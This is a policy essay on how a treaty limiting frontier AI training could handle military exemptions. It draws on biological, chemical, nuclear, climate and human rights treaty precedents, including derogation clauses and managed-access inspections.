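| **Logistics planning:** a ministry uses a model to route supplies | Permitted for disaster relief, forbidden for ammunition | Permitted for both, unless they support an unlawful attack | State whether supplying armed forces is allowed, and how to treat a system that does both jobs |
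| **Training:** a ministry trains a general-purpose model in a military data centre | Unclear, because the model has no single purpose yet | Permitted | Apply the rules on training to every run above a threshold, whatever its owner or purpose |

Neither reading works well for all four. The non-military reading would forbid an army to repair its own computers. No major power would accept that, and it would make nobody safer. This reading would also forbid militaries to analyse satellite pictures, which may be one of the few ways for a rival to discover an unreported data centre. The non-aggressive reading permits nearly everything in the table, so it adds little to the UN Charter.

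Cyber defence is harder to judge than it appears in the table, because the model does the same work whether its user means to repair a flaw or exploit it. It would help to look only at whose network the army is searching, but a flaw in the army's copy of common software is also in everyone else's. A clause could require the army to report such flaws to the software's maker within a fixed time, which would be easier to check than the army's intentions.

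If drafters of an AI treaty copied the Antarctic Treaty's permission to use military staff and equipment for "scientific research", a ministry could describe nearly any large training run as research. In Antarctica, scientists publish their results and visitors can see the drilling rig. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors can at least measure uranium to check that nuclear work is peaceful. Inspectors would find no comparable sign of a general-purpose model's purpose in its parameters.

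The position of the phrase in the treaty matters as much as its meaning. If the treaty instead began *this treaty applies to AI for peaceful purposes*, the non-military reading would exclude every defence project, much as the UN's phrase "the non-military domain" does, while the non-aggressive reading would keep most of them covered. A government that wanted to protect its armed forces would therefore argue for the non-military reading of this clause, but for the non-aggressive reading of a rule that limited AI to peaceful purposes.

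Drafters could keep "peaceful purposes" in the preamble, where it may help a reluctant government to sign. In the articles, they could follow the Seabed Treaty and name what they want to control. For frontier AI, they would name training runs above a given size, tests for particular abilities, and perhaps particular uses such as launching nuclear weapons without a human decision. A defence ministry would then know which of its projects the treaty covered without arguing that any of them was peaceful.

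## Weapons treaties that permit some military programmes

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also uses the phrase "peaceful purposes", but its ban applies equally to armed forces and civilians. Under Article I, a party may never develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins unless their types and quantities are justified for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, chiefly with vaccines, and protective work includes masks, detectors and decontamination. An army laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

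The Biological Weapons Convention covers the military but permits some military work, such as vaccine programmes. Article I sets no numerical limit on how much anthrax such a programme can justify, and the convention has no inspectors. A party that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's main negotiators, had a veto.

### Fifty institutes with a civilian cover

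According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States announced the end of its offensive biological programme on 25 November 1969 and destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. At about the same time, the Soviet government decided to do nearly the opposite and set up a large programme to exploit new biotechnology, including genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (2016).

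The programme ran for nearly two decades. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that it included five defence ministry laboratories and a separate complex of nearly 50 research institutes and factories. The complex worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, an apparently civilian pharmaceutical organisation.

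Other governments had one strong clue in 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory, and concluded in 1994 that spores had escaped from it. By then two senior scientists had defected, in 1989 and 1992, and revealed the full size of the programme, and President Yeltsin had acknowledged it.

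The Soviet programme was never part of the defensive work that the convention permits, because producing anthrax by the tonne for use in weapons has no protective justification. It would have been just as illegal, and just as secret, if the convention had allowed no defensive work at all. The lack of inspections did more to keep it hidden than the permission for defensive work did. When British and American specialists visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991, after the first defection, they saw test chambers and production capacity that vaccine work could hardly explain, although their hosts denied any offensive purpose.

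Because the treaty permitted some biological work, the Soviet government could more easily explain away suspicious activity. A country with legal vaccine laboratories has an innocent explanation for fermenters, animal tests and stocks of dangerous germs. Inspectors would have found the factories easier to judge than the research institutes, where a small offensive project can look much like a defensive one.

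### The American projects disclosed in 2001

In a second case, the exemption for permitted military work itself caused the trouble. On 4 September 2001, *The New York Times* described three secret American projects. In Clear Vision, the Central Intelligence Agency built and tested a model of a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. In Bacchus, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment to see whether terrorists could do so unnoticed, and used it to produce harmless stand-ins for anthrax. In Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, to test the American vaccine against it.

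The government argued in its defence that it could not protect people from weapons it did not understand. This is a serious argument, because nobody can design a detector without knowing how far a bomblet spreads its spores, or be sure that a vaccine works against a new strain without testing it.

Critics focused on the bomblet. The second paragraph of Article I bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs for hostile purposes and, unlike the first, makes no allowance for protective work. Whether the ban covers a copy built for tests and filled with a harmless substance depends on whether the purpose that counts is that of the Soviet engineer who designed the original or the American who copied it. Officials in Washington had also disagreed about this.

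The wider dispute is about intent. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019), some people argue that almost any activity with a defensive intent complies with the convention, while others think this reading could increase the risk of biological weapons. The legal study *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent* says the area between banned offence and permitted defence "is gray, and it is wide". Rivals who see a country building germ bomblets in secret can't be sure of its intentions, and they may respond with projects that they also call defensive.

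Secrecy made the American projects look worse than they probably were. Parties to the treaty have exchanged yearly declarations about their biological work since 1987, but the United States omitted Clear Vision from its declarations, according to Wikipedia's *Project Clear Vision*.

In July 2001, about six weeks before the newspaper report, the United States had also rejected a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the convention, which still has no inspectors. The American delegation said the draft "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

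Inspections might have exposed the Soviet factories, but they would not have settled the argument over the bomblet, because the two sides broadly agreed on what the CIA had built and disagreed about what the convention allowed. Settling that argument would have required the drafters to set a clearer boundary between permitted and prohibited work.

### Grams of nerve agent, but not tonnes

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses the same method and adds numerical limits. It defines a chemical weapon to include any toxic chemical, unless the chemical is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity. An air force may therefore keep hydrazine, which is very poisonous, to use as fuel.

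The convention defines its ban by purpose and does not exempt particular institutions, so moving work from one ministry to another does not change whether it is allowed. If defence ministries were exempt, an army could make as much sarin, a nerve agent, as it liked. Under the actual rule, an army may make a little sarin to test its masks, but any army or civilian company that makes sarin for use as a weapon breaks the ban.

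The words "types and quantities" also mean that a government's stated intention is not the only evidence. For the most dangerous group of chemicals, which includes sarin, the convention sets limits:

- a country may never hold more than one tonne in total for all permitted purposes
- it may make them at one small declared facility, whose reaction vessels may not hold more than 100 litres each or 500 litres together
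- it may make up to ten kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other declared facility

International inspectors check these facilities. A country that holds more than one tonne has broken the convention, and nobody has to prove what it intended to do with the chemicals. The limit does not make the permitted stock harmless, because a tonne is still a great deal of nerve agent.

The purpose test also covers chemicals that the drafters never listed. The nerve agent in the 2018 Salisbury poisoning belonged to a family called Novichok, which the convention's lists did not include until 2020. It was still a chemical weapon because its user meant to poison people.

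The convention's weakest permitted purpose is law enforcement, including riot control, for which it sets no comparable limit on quantity. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic aerosol into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, killing more than 120 of the hostages. Some governments worried that armies could develop similar chemicals and call them police equipment. The parties did not vote until December 2021 to declare the use of such aerosols inconsistent with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Separating police use from military use was as hard here as separating public security from national security in the EU's AI Act.

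### Taking uranium out of safeguards

Unusually, nuclear law allows a state to remove bomb material from inspection for a military purpose. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bans most of its members from making nuclear weapons but does not forbid other military uses of nuclear energy. Some governments negotiating it in the 1960s wanted to keep the option of nuclear-powered ships.

These members must accept safeguards, a system of records and inspections that checks whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, runs the system and published its standard agreement, INFCIRC/153, in 1972. Paragraph 14 sets out what a state must do to use material in a permitted military activity:

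1. The state informs the IAEA of the activity. It must make clear that this use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material peaceful, and that the material will not go into nuclear explosives while it is outside safeguards.
2. The state and the IAEA make an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material, and of any exports.
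4. Safeguards apply again as soon as the material returns to a peaceful activity.

The IAEA has to agree to each arrangement, but only to its timing, procedures and reporting. It learns how much uranium has gone to the navy for the submarine, but its agreement "shall not involve any approval or classified knowledge of the military activity".

Under the same document, a state can ask for a general exemption for small amounts of nuclear material, but only up to about one kilogram of plutonium and highly enriched uranium combined, whereas paragraph 14 has no limit. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, calls paragraph 14 a loophole and expects three submarine programmes to put several thousand kilograms of enriched uranium, some of it weapons-grade, outside safeguards. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of weapons-grade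 uranium as enough for one bomb, so a tonne would be enough for forty.

### Three countries that want nuclear submarines

Nobody had put such an arrangement into practice by September 2021, when Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence partnership that will supply Australia with eight nuclear-powered submarines. The submarines will carry conventional weapons, but their reactors will use weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA (2023) reported that Australia formally asked in March 2023 for talks under paragraph 14.

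The partners' main technical argument is that Australia will receive the fuel inside welded reactors that last as long as the submarine. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess spent fuel or open the reactors. To divert the fuel, a navy would have to take a submarine out of service and cut open its reactor, which would be slow and hard to hide. Rauf asks whether a later government could reverse those promises, and it could, but its allies would probably notice before it had done so.

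Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating in 2026. In *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement from Australia's embassy and UN mission in Vienna, the three AUKUS partners told the IAEA's Board of Governors in June that the two sides had met again in Australia in March and that inspectors had taken environmental samples at relevant sites. There was still no arrangement by 10 September, when the UK promised in *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2026) that the Board would receive one "for appropriate action" once Australia and the IAEA's staff had agreed it. Whether that phrase means a vote to approve the arrangement or only an acknowledgement is disputed.

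China leads the opposition and puts the subject on the agenda of every regular Board meeting. According to Mayhew, who defends the partnership's legal position, the opponents mainly want a special committee of the Board to negotiate a standard arrangement for every country. The AUKUS partners reply that a state has a right to negotiate with the IAEA in confidence. China has strategic reasons to delay the submarines, but its procedural point has some merit. Later applicants will cite the first arrangement as a model, and 31 other governments on the 35-member Board have an interest in its terms.

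Brazil has wanted a nuclear submarine for decades and plans to fuel it with low-enriched uranium, which cannot be used in a bomb without further enrichment. Article 13 of its safeguards agreement provides for "special procedures" in place of paragraph 14. Brazil sent its first proposal in 2022 and told a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in May 2026 that regular consultations had continued since then (Brazil, 2026). Rauf writes that these talks have reportedly made more early progress than Australia's, but that other governments still do not clearly understand the procedures.

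South Korea followed in May 2026, when it published a plan to launch its first nuclear submarine in the mid-2030s, fuelled by domestically produced low-enriched uranium. Davenport points out that the same enrichment technology could produce weapons-grade uranium (*South Korea Announces Plans for Nuclear-Powered Submarines*, 2026). On 7 September the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that South Korea had officially asked to begin consultations under paragraph 14 (Financial News, *Submission of IAEA CSA Intent Letter Marks 'First Step' Toward International Approval*, 2026).

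The risk therefore depends on a country's ability to enrich uranium as well as on the fuel it holds. Australia will hold the more dangerous uranium but cannot make it, while Brazil and South Korea would have safer fuel and the factories to enrich it further. Safeguards would still apply to those factories, unless a government managed to describe part of a factory as naval work.

For about fifty years, paragraph 14 did little visible harm because hardly any government needed it. Its terms matter now, and governments are negotiating them after choosing their submarines. Grossi said in Seoul in April that South Korea must reach safeguards agreements before going ahead with its submarine plan (Park, 2026, *S. Korea required to make ironclad nonproliferation guarantee over nuclear submarine plan*).

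### Military fuel in the climate treaties

Climate treaties show what happens when a reporting system leaves armed forces partly out, though they do not ban or permit any military programme. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. A decision adopted with the protocol excluded two kinds of emissions from national totals: those from fuel for international shipping and aviation, which can include military journeys, and those from multilateral operations under the UN Charter. Countries were supposed to report both separately. Fuel burned at domestic bases still counted towards national totals, so the military exemption was narrower than people often say.

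The Pentagon had pressed for these terms because it feared that limits on fuel would constrain its operations. The United States got them but never ratified the protocol, so every other party was left with an exemption that had failed to secure US participation. The delegates at Oslo had avoided this outcome in the landmine treaty three months earlier.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 does not mention armed forces, so the Kyoto exclusion did not automatically carry over. However, each country chooses its own target, and the reporting rules let governments combine figures to protect "confidential business and military information". A government can include its air force's fuel in a larger category, from which outsiders cannot separate it. Some governments report almost nothing identifiable as military.

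Scientists for Global Responsibility and the Conflict and Environment Observatory estimated the world's military carbon footprint at about 5.5 per cent of global emissions in 2022, with a range from 3.3 to 7 per cent. They extrapolated from the few armed forces that publish usable data and included the factories that supply them, but not the fires and rebuilding that wars cause. Nobody can say with confidence whether military emissions are rising, or whether an army that promises to cut its emissions has done so.

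Fuel is easy to measure, and armed forces keep careful records of it, but the treaties do not require states to publish a separate total. A rival could learn little about any particular operation from a single yearly figure, so secrecy is a much better reason to withhold the details than to withhold the total.

### Which permitted zones stayed within bounds

| Permitted zone | Declared limit | Can anyone measure it? | Outside checks | How easy is relabelling? |
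|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological defence | None | Poorly; a small culture can be regrown | None | Very easy for research, harder for large factories |
| Nerve agents for protection | One tonne per country | Yes, by weight and vessel size | Inspection of declared sites | Hard above the limit |
| Submarine fuel | None, but the state must declare the total | Yes, before and after use | Suspended in part during use | Hard for sealed reactors, easier where the state makes its own fuel |
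| Military emissions | None | Yes, from fuel records | Reviews of national reports, with military data often merged | Easy, by merging categories |

A limit, a way to measure compliance and outside inspection work much better together than any of them does alone, so no single feature explains the differences between these agreements. Military emissions are easy to measure, but the data are poor because governments are not required to publish them separately. Inspectors would help less with biological weapons than with chemical weapons, because they would have no agreed quantity to check their findings against.

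An AI treaty could measure military exemptions in computing power. Drafters could allow each party a declared amount of military training each year, or let it withdraw a stated number of AI chips from inspection for a stated period, as paragraph 14 does with uranium. The size of a training run would also be some evidence of its purpose. For example, other parties could question a ministry's claim that it was using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a radar classifier.

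An AI treaty would have to account for two differences from chemicals and uranium. A gram of sarin is as deadly now as it was in 1993, but developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing power, so a fixed limit on computing power would permit increasingly dangerous models. Returning a submarine's uranium to safeguards also ends its military use, whereas a ministry that returned its chips would keep the model it had trained on them, so safeguards would have to resume on the chips and cover the model too.

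An allowance for "protective" AI would be the easiest to abuse. If the treaty let a ministry train unreported models to defend its own networks, the ministry could use them to attack as easily as to repair, as with cyber defence under a "peaceful purposes" rule. It might honestly describe the work as defensive, like the builders of the American bomblet, but its rivals would be no better able to tell whether that was true. Under the chemical convention's method, the ministry could still do this work, but it would have to declare the site and stay under a limit on computing power. A larger training run would break the treaty whatever its stated purpose.

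## Temporary derogations with notice and review

A derogation is meant to end when the emergency does, whereas an allowance for protective work applies in peace as well as war, so a state can rely on it for decades. The best-tested derogation clauses are Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN human rights treaty of 1966, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

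### Five conditions for suspending a right

Both articles require a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) defines this as an exceptional crisis, actual or imminent, that affects the whole population and threatens the community's organised life. *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), from the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the ICCPR, adds that even a war qualifies only if it threatens the nation's life. Under the ICCPR, the government must also officially proclaim the emergency.

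The second condition is **strict necessity**. A government may suspend a right only "to the extent strictly required by the exigencies of the situation". The UN Human Rights Committee applies this limit to how long the suspension lasts, where it takes effect and what it covers. It also expects the government to justify each measure as well as the emergency. A valid derogation therefore never makes a right entirely inapplicable.

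**Some duties can never be suspended.** Both treaties protect the right to life and prohibit torture, slavery and retroactive criminal punishment even in an emergency, although the European Convention excepts deaths from lawful acts of war. The ICCPR's list also includes freedom of thought and a ban on imprisoning people for failing to fulfil a contract. The Committee says some duties are on the list because no emergency could make it necessary to suspend them. A derogation must also not breach the state's other obligations under international law.

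A state that suspends provisions of the ICCPR must immediately notify the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why. It must notify them again if it extends the measures. The European Convention sets no deadline, but its supervisory bodies have accepted a delay of twelve days and rejected delays of three and four months. A state that gives no official and public notice cannot rely on Article 15, the Convention's derogation clause.

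The conditions are weakest on duration. Neither article sets a maximum length, and each requires only that the state announce when the derogation has ended. The UN Committee insists that derogations be temporary, but the European Court has never required the emergency itself to be temporary. The Court does, however, apply the necessity test more strictly as an emergency subsides.

### What happened when judges looked

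Army officers seized power in Greece in 1967 and suspended many rights, citing the danger of a communist takeover. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time examined cases before they could reach the Court. In the *Greek Case* (1969), the Commission found no emergency that justified the derogation. It also found that Greece had reported some measures four months late and had not supplied all the legal texts. The review could not keep the government in the system. Greece left the Council of Europe that December and returned only in 1974, after the regime had fallen.

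The United Kingdom derogated after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A new law let it detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without charge if it could not deport them because they risked torture abroad. The European Court of Human Rights' *A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009) describes how a special British tribunal examined secret evidence and agreed there was an emergency. Eight of the nine judges in the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, also agreed. But the Lords ruled in 2004 that the detentions went further than the emergency required and discriminated against foreigners, since British citizens also posed a threat.

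The European Court agreed on both points. It largely left the national authorities to decide whether there was an emergency, but still found the detentions unlawful. A reviewing body for AI could likewise defer to a government about the danger while closely examining what it wants to hide. But the judgment came more than seven years after the first detentions, and ECHR Blog's *Two Grand Chamber Judgments Today* (2009) notes that the Court awarded much less compensation than usual, partly because the government had devised the scheme in good faith.

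Critics think the Court defers too much. It gives governments a "wide margin of appreciation" in deciding whether an emergency exists, and has seldom rejected a government's claim that one does. One exception was *Dareskizb v. Armenia* (2021), in which the Court held that Armenia had not shown that the 2008 election protests in Yerevan threatened the life of the nation.

Deference also allows emergencies to become permanent. In 2001 the Court upheld a detention in Northern Ireland under a derogation that was more than ten years old. *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, a study of state practice, argues that governments misuse Article 15 for long, entrenched emergencies. Governments can also use emergency powers for other purposes. France adopted emergency powers after terrorist attacks, and the authorities then used them to confine people suspected of violence around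 a climate summit (*Domenjoud v. France*, 2024, listed in the European Court of Human Rights' *Article 15* updates).

### Who gives notice, and who stays silent

Many governments never derogate, even in a real emergency. In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss counted 586 derogations from the ICCPR and the European and American human rights conventions by 33 states, 264 of them by Peru. They found that only about 20 per cent of the states that experienced an emergency between 1977 and 2007 derogated.

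Stable democracies whose courts could overrule the government were the most likely to derogate. Hafner-Burton and colleagues attribute this to domestic politics, because a notice helps persuade voters and judges that a restriction is lawful and temporary, and gives them a standard to hold the government to. A government that fears neither voters nor judges has little reason to file. For some such governments, filing a notice may be worse than breaching the treaty without one, because it draws attention to repression that would otherwise stay hidden.

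When states did derogate, on average 89 per cent of a country's notices in a given year named the suspended rights and 86 per cent gave an expected duration. The bigger problem is that some states give no notice. The UN Human Rights Committee reports that it has sometimes learned of a state of emergency only by chance, while reading a government's periodic report. It therefore reviews emergency measures whether or not the state has given notice.

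The pandemic produced the same gap on a larger scale. Helfer (2021), in *Rethinking Derogations from Human Rights Treaties*, notes that many more states adopted emergency measures than derogated. By early May 2020, 14 of the ICCPR's 173 parties, 10 of the European Convention's 47 and 12 of the American Convention's 24 had filed notices. Some governments may have thought that the limits on rights the treaties ordinarily allow were enough, so a state that filed no notice was not necessarily in breach. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of these derogations, found that they did not fit the earlier pattern in which democracies derogated most.

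Ukraine has used the system much as its drafters intended. It derogated in 2015 because of the war in the east, and again within days of Russia's full invasion in February 2022, listing the rights it might restrict. Its parliament then renewed martial law for up to 90 days at a time, and in 2024 the government shortened the list of rights. Judges have done less to test Ukraine's claims. In *Khlebik v. Ukraine* (2017), the European Court did not examine the derogation because neither side had asked it to. The landmine treaty gave Ukraine no option to derogate.

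### Exemptions that a government has to apply for

Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a government that needs a banned chemical must first get the other parties' permission. The protocol has no general exemption for armed forces.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, which the parties adopted in 1992, counts a use as "essential" only if no acceptable alternative is feasible and the use is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Even then, the parties should allow new production only if existing stocks are inadequate and the applicant has taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use. For most chemicals, a government applies at least nine months before the parties meet. A panel of technical experts reviews the quantity, the expected duration and the alternatives, and reports at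 least three months before the meeting. The panel's later reports also consider whether earlier exemptions should end.

Exemptions shrank under this system. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* records 14,281 tonnes for 1996 and 2,039 tonnes for 2006, although the total rose between 2001 and 2004. Most of the exempted tonnage was chlorofluorocarbons for inhalers used to treat asthma and other lung diseases. The United States' allowance for inhalers fell from 1,820 tonnes in a 2005 rule from its environment agency (EPA, *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*) to 167 tonnes in the agency's rule for 2007. Manufacturers had developed substitutes, and the last inhaler exemptions were due to end in 2016, according to APCTT (2016), a UN technology centre.

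An AI treaty could copy the limits on quantity and the expert panel, but probably not the vote. No government under attack would wait nine months for other countries, perhaps including its enemy's allies, to decide whether its project was essential. Engineers also could not develop a substitute for secrecy, so exemptions for secret training runs would not shrink on their own. The procedure would work better in peacetime, when the parties could use it to set each country's yearly allowance for military training runs.

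### North Korea and one remaining day

The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no derogation clause, so a party that wants to escape its main duties has to withdraw. Article X allows this if the party decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The party makes that judgement itself, but it must state the events in a notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. The notice is due three months before withdrawal, which gives other governments time to respond.

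North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 12 March 1993, soon after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites. It cited a joint military exercise by the United States and South Korea and the agency's alleged bias. The Security Council asked it to reconsider, and American diplomats opened talks. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. A 1994 agreement then froze its plutonium production for about eight years.

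The freeze collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the treaty would take effect the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Many governments replied that the suspended notice had lapsed and that withdrawing required a new three months' notice. The IAEA referred the matter to the Security Council, which took no action against North Korea until it tested missiles and a nuclear device in 2006. The treaty's parties have never formally settled North Korea's status.

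The notice period worked in 1993 because other governments used it to negotiate, and failed in 2003 because North Korea evaded it and nobody imposed a penalty. Drafters of an AI treaty could prevent this evasion with one sentence stating that a notice has no further effect once a party suspends or cancels it, but the lack of a penalty is harder to fix. The case also shows the risk of offering only withdrawal, since North Korea's departure ended all its duties under the treaty, including inspections.

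### Why an exit should cost something

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains how an escape clause can keep a state inside a treaty. In its model, two governments bargain over a trade agreement and then repeatedly choose how far to protect their own industries. Occasionally an unexpected shock, such as a fall in prices, puts one of them under intense domestic pressure to break the agreement. If there is no escape clause, that government breaks the rules, the other retaliates, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets it protect its industry for a while, openly accepting a penalty, and then resume cooperating with its reputation intact.

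If the penalty for using an escape clause is too low, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if the penalty is too high, a government facing a severe shock abandons the agreement instead. Rosendorff and Milner find that a moderate penalty makes agreements easier to conclude and more durable.

Their argument needs one change for secret training runs. Suppose a government gains *g* by keeping a run secret, loses *k* by using the escape clause, and loses cooperation worth *V* if it is caught cheating. If others are sure to notice cheating, as they usually are with a tariff, the government will report the run when *g* is less than *k*. When *g* is greater, it will use the clause as long as *k* is less than *V*. But if others discover a hidden run only with probability *p*, the expected loss from cheating is *pV*, so the government will use the clause only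 if *k* is less than *pV*. If the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, *k* must be less than a fifth of *V*.

An AI treaty therefore cannot make its derogation very burdensome to use unless the parties are good at detecting hidden runs. Rosendorff and Milner also assume that shocks in the two countries are independent, though they say that relaxing this would not change their main result. But a secret military run can itself create the rival's emergency, which links the two countries' shocks more directly than a fall in prices that hits both.

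### A derogation for the reporting rule

A derogation from the duty to report training runs might read as follows:

1. **Trigger:** *A party may postpone its reports during a war or other actual or imminent emergency that threatens its population or territory, so far as secrecy is strictly required. Competition over AI is not such an emergency.*
2. **Notice:** *It shall notify all parties seven days before it first postpones a report, or within three days afterwards if an attack makes earlier notice impossible. The notice shall describe the emergency, but need not say whether any run is planned.*
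3. **Confidential annex:** *Before each run, it shall tell the review panel alone the run's approximate computing power, its general purpose, the reasons for secrecy and the safety precautions.*
4. **Duties that continue:** *It shall keep full records, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect the model's parameters from theft, and tell the panel at once of any theft or loss of control.*
5. **Expiry:** *The derogation ends after 90 days unless the party renews it with reasons. After one year, each renewal needs the panel's consent. Within 60 days of the end, the party shall file every postponed report.*
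6. **Review:** *Seven experts with security clearance shall decide within 21 days whether the conditions are met, and may examine an emergency even without a notice. If the conditions are not met, the duty to report applies again. The panel may warn all parties of a danger without identifying the run.*

The fourth paragraph adds duties that the reporting rule does not contain, so the treaty would have to impose them in peacetime too. It includes them because a government at war has no good reason to leave its model easy to steal. To put the derogating party at a moderate disadvantage, the treaty could also stop sending it other countries' detailed reports while it withholds its own, though it should still receive warnings of danger.

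### A secret run in wartime

Suppose a neighbour invades a party to this treaty, and the invaded country's defence ministry wants to spend four months training a model with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to break the invader's codes and find its missile launchers. An ordinary report would expose the training data, and if it revealed the training site, the invader could bomb the site.

The ministry easily meets the trigger, and its government notifies the other parties in the first week of the war. The panel learns the run's rough size and purpose but not its location. The panel would probably accept that the code and data must stay secret. It would examine more closely a second run, for a model to forecast tax revenue, because the war does not explain why that run has to be secret. The government renews the derogation once to cover all four months. If the war lasts two years, the government needs the panel's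 consent for every renewal in the second year.

The invader is also at war and could claim the same right. The trade panel that reviewed Russia's transit measures declined to ask who had caused the emergency. An AI treaty could copy the human rights rule that a derogation must not breach a state's other international obligations, which would give the treaty's review panel grounds to refuse an aggressor's derogation. Major powers might resist this. The requirement of a threat to the state's own population or territory would also exclude many wars fought abroad. According to the European Court of Human Rights, no state has derogated from the European Convention for a military mission outside its territory.

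The arrangement disadvantages everyone else, who receive the full report only after the war, when the model may be two years old, and depend on seven experts to warn them until then. Under a scope exclusion, they would get neither the report nor the warnings.

### Does the notice give away the secret?

A defence ministry might object that giving notice of a derogation would help expose the activity it wants to keep secret. If a government files a notice only when it has something to hide, its enemies will know to start looking whenever it files one.

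In human rights practice, states usually notify the Council of Europe that their measures "may" involve a derogation, without conceding that they will. An AI notice could similarly cover a period rather than a particular training run. If every government at war filed one in the first week, whether or not it planned to train anything, an invader could not infer from the notice that a training run was planned.

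The confidential annex is more dangerous, because foreign intelligence services would try hard to recruit or hack the seven experts. The government could reduce the damage from a leak by giving only rough figures and leaving out the location, but it could not remove the risk. Some ministries would rather break the treaty than accept that risk, especially if they thought nobody would find out.

The objection is strongest before a war starts. A government that expects an invasion within weeks may want its model ready by then, but giving notice would reveal that expectation to the enemy. The government could wait for the attack and use the three-day rule, but only for a training run that had not yet begun. Any earlier run would have required an ordinary report, so the government could not lawfully have a secret model on the first day of the war without giving notice in advance.

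## Checking classified AI programmes without exposing their secrets

The experts reviewing such a derogation would know only what the government chose to tell them about its secret run. In peacetime a defence ministry would have no emergency to cite, so it would have to report its runs like any other developer. Its rivals would want evidence that the reports were true.

An inspector checking the reporting rule needs to know only whether the site carried out a training run above the threshold without reporting it, and whether the reported runs were about as large as the government stated. The inspector can establish this without knowing what a model is for. But the most direct evidence is the training code, the training data and the saved copies of the model, which the ministry most wants to protect. The code contains the ministry's designs, and anyone who tests the model learns what it can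 do. The training data and the site's location can be just as sensitive.

### A chemical weapons inspection, hour by hour

Managed access is a set of inspection rules that lets a state shield secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a detailed version for challenge inspections, the surprise inspections that one party can demand of another. As the Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains, these can take place at any facility, declared or undeclared, so a military base is not exempt. The convention's rules, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, set out these steps:

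1. **Request.** The requesting state names the country, the size and type of the site, and the rule it suspects the country of breaking, and supplies its evidence.
2. **Notice.** The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. None of them may be a national of either state.
3. **Perimeter.** The requesting state draws a line around the site. If the inspected state rejects it, it has 24 hours from the team's landing to propose another, which must enclose the whole of the first. It must bring the team to the site within 36 hours of landing. If the two sides still disagree 72 hours after the team gets there, the inspected state's line stands.
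4. **Exits.** From 12 hours after the landing, the state must record every vehicle that leaves. Once the inspectors arrive they watch the exits themselves, and may inspect departing vehicles but not people or their private cars.
5. **Entry.** The state must let the team inside the requested perimeter within 108 hours of its landing.
6. **Shielding.** The state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether certain chemicals are present. It may also ask the inspectors to pick a set number of buildings or rooms instead of seeing them all.
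7. **Other proof.** For anything it shields, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that the object or room has nothing to do with the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look in from the doorway.
8. **Report.** The inspection ends after 84 hours unless the state agrees to extend it. The inspectors report what they found and how far the state cooperated.

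Inspecting rooms at random protects secrets because the inspectors never see most of the site, but the state cannot know in advance which rooms they will choose. If 5 of 100 rooms contain evidence and the inspectors pick 20, they have about a 68 per cent chance of entering at least one of the five.

The seventh step keeps the sixth from becoming a loophole. A state may take measures to protect its national security, but not to conceal a violation, so whenever it covers a machine, it must still show that the cover isn't hiding one.

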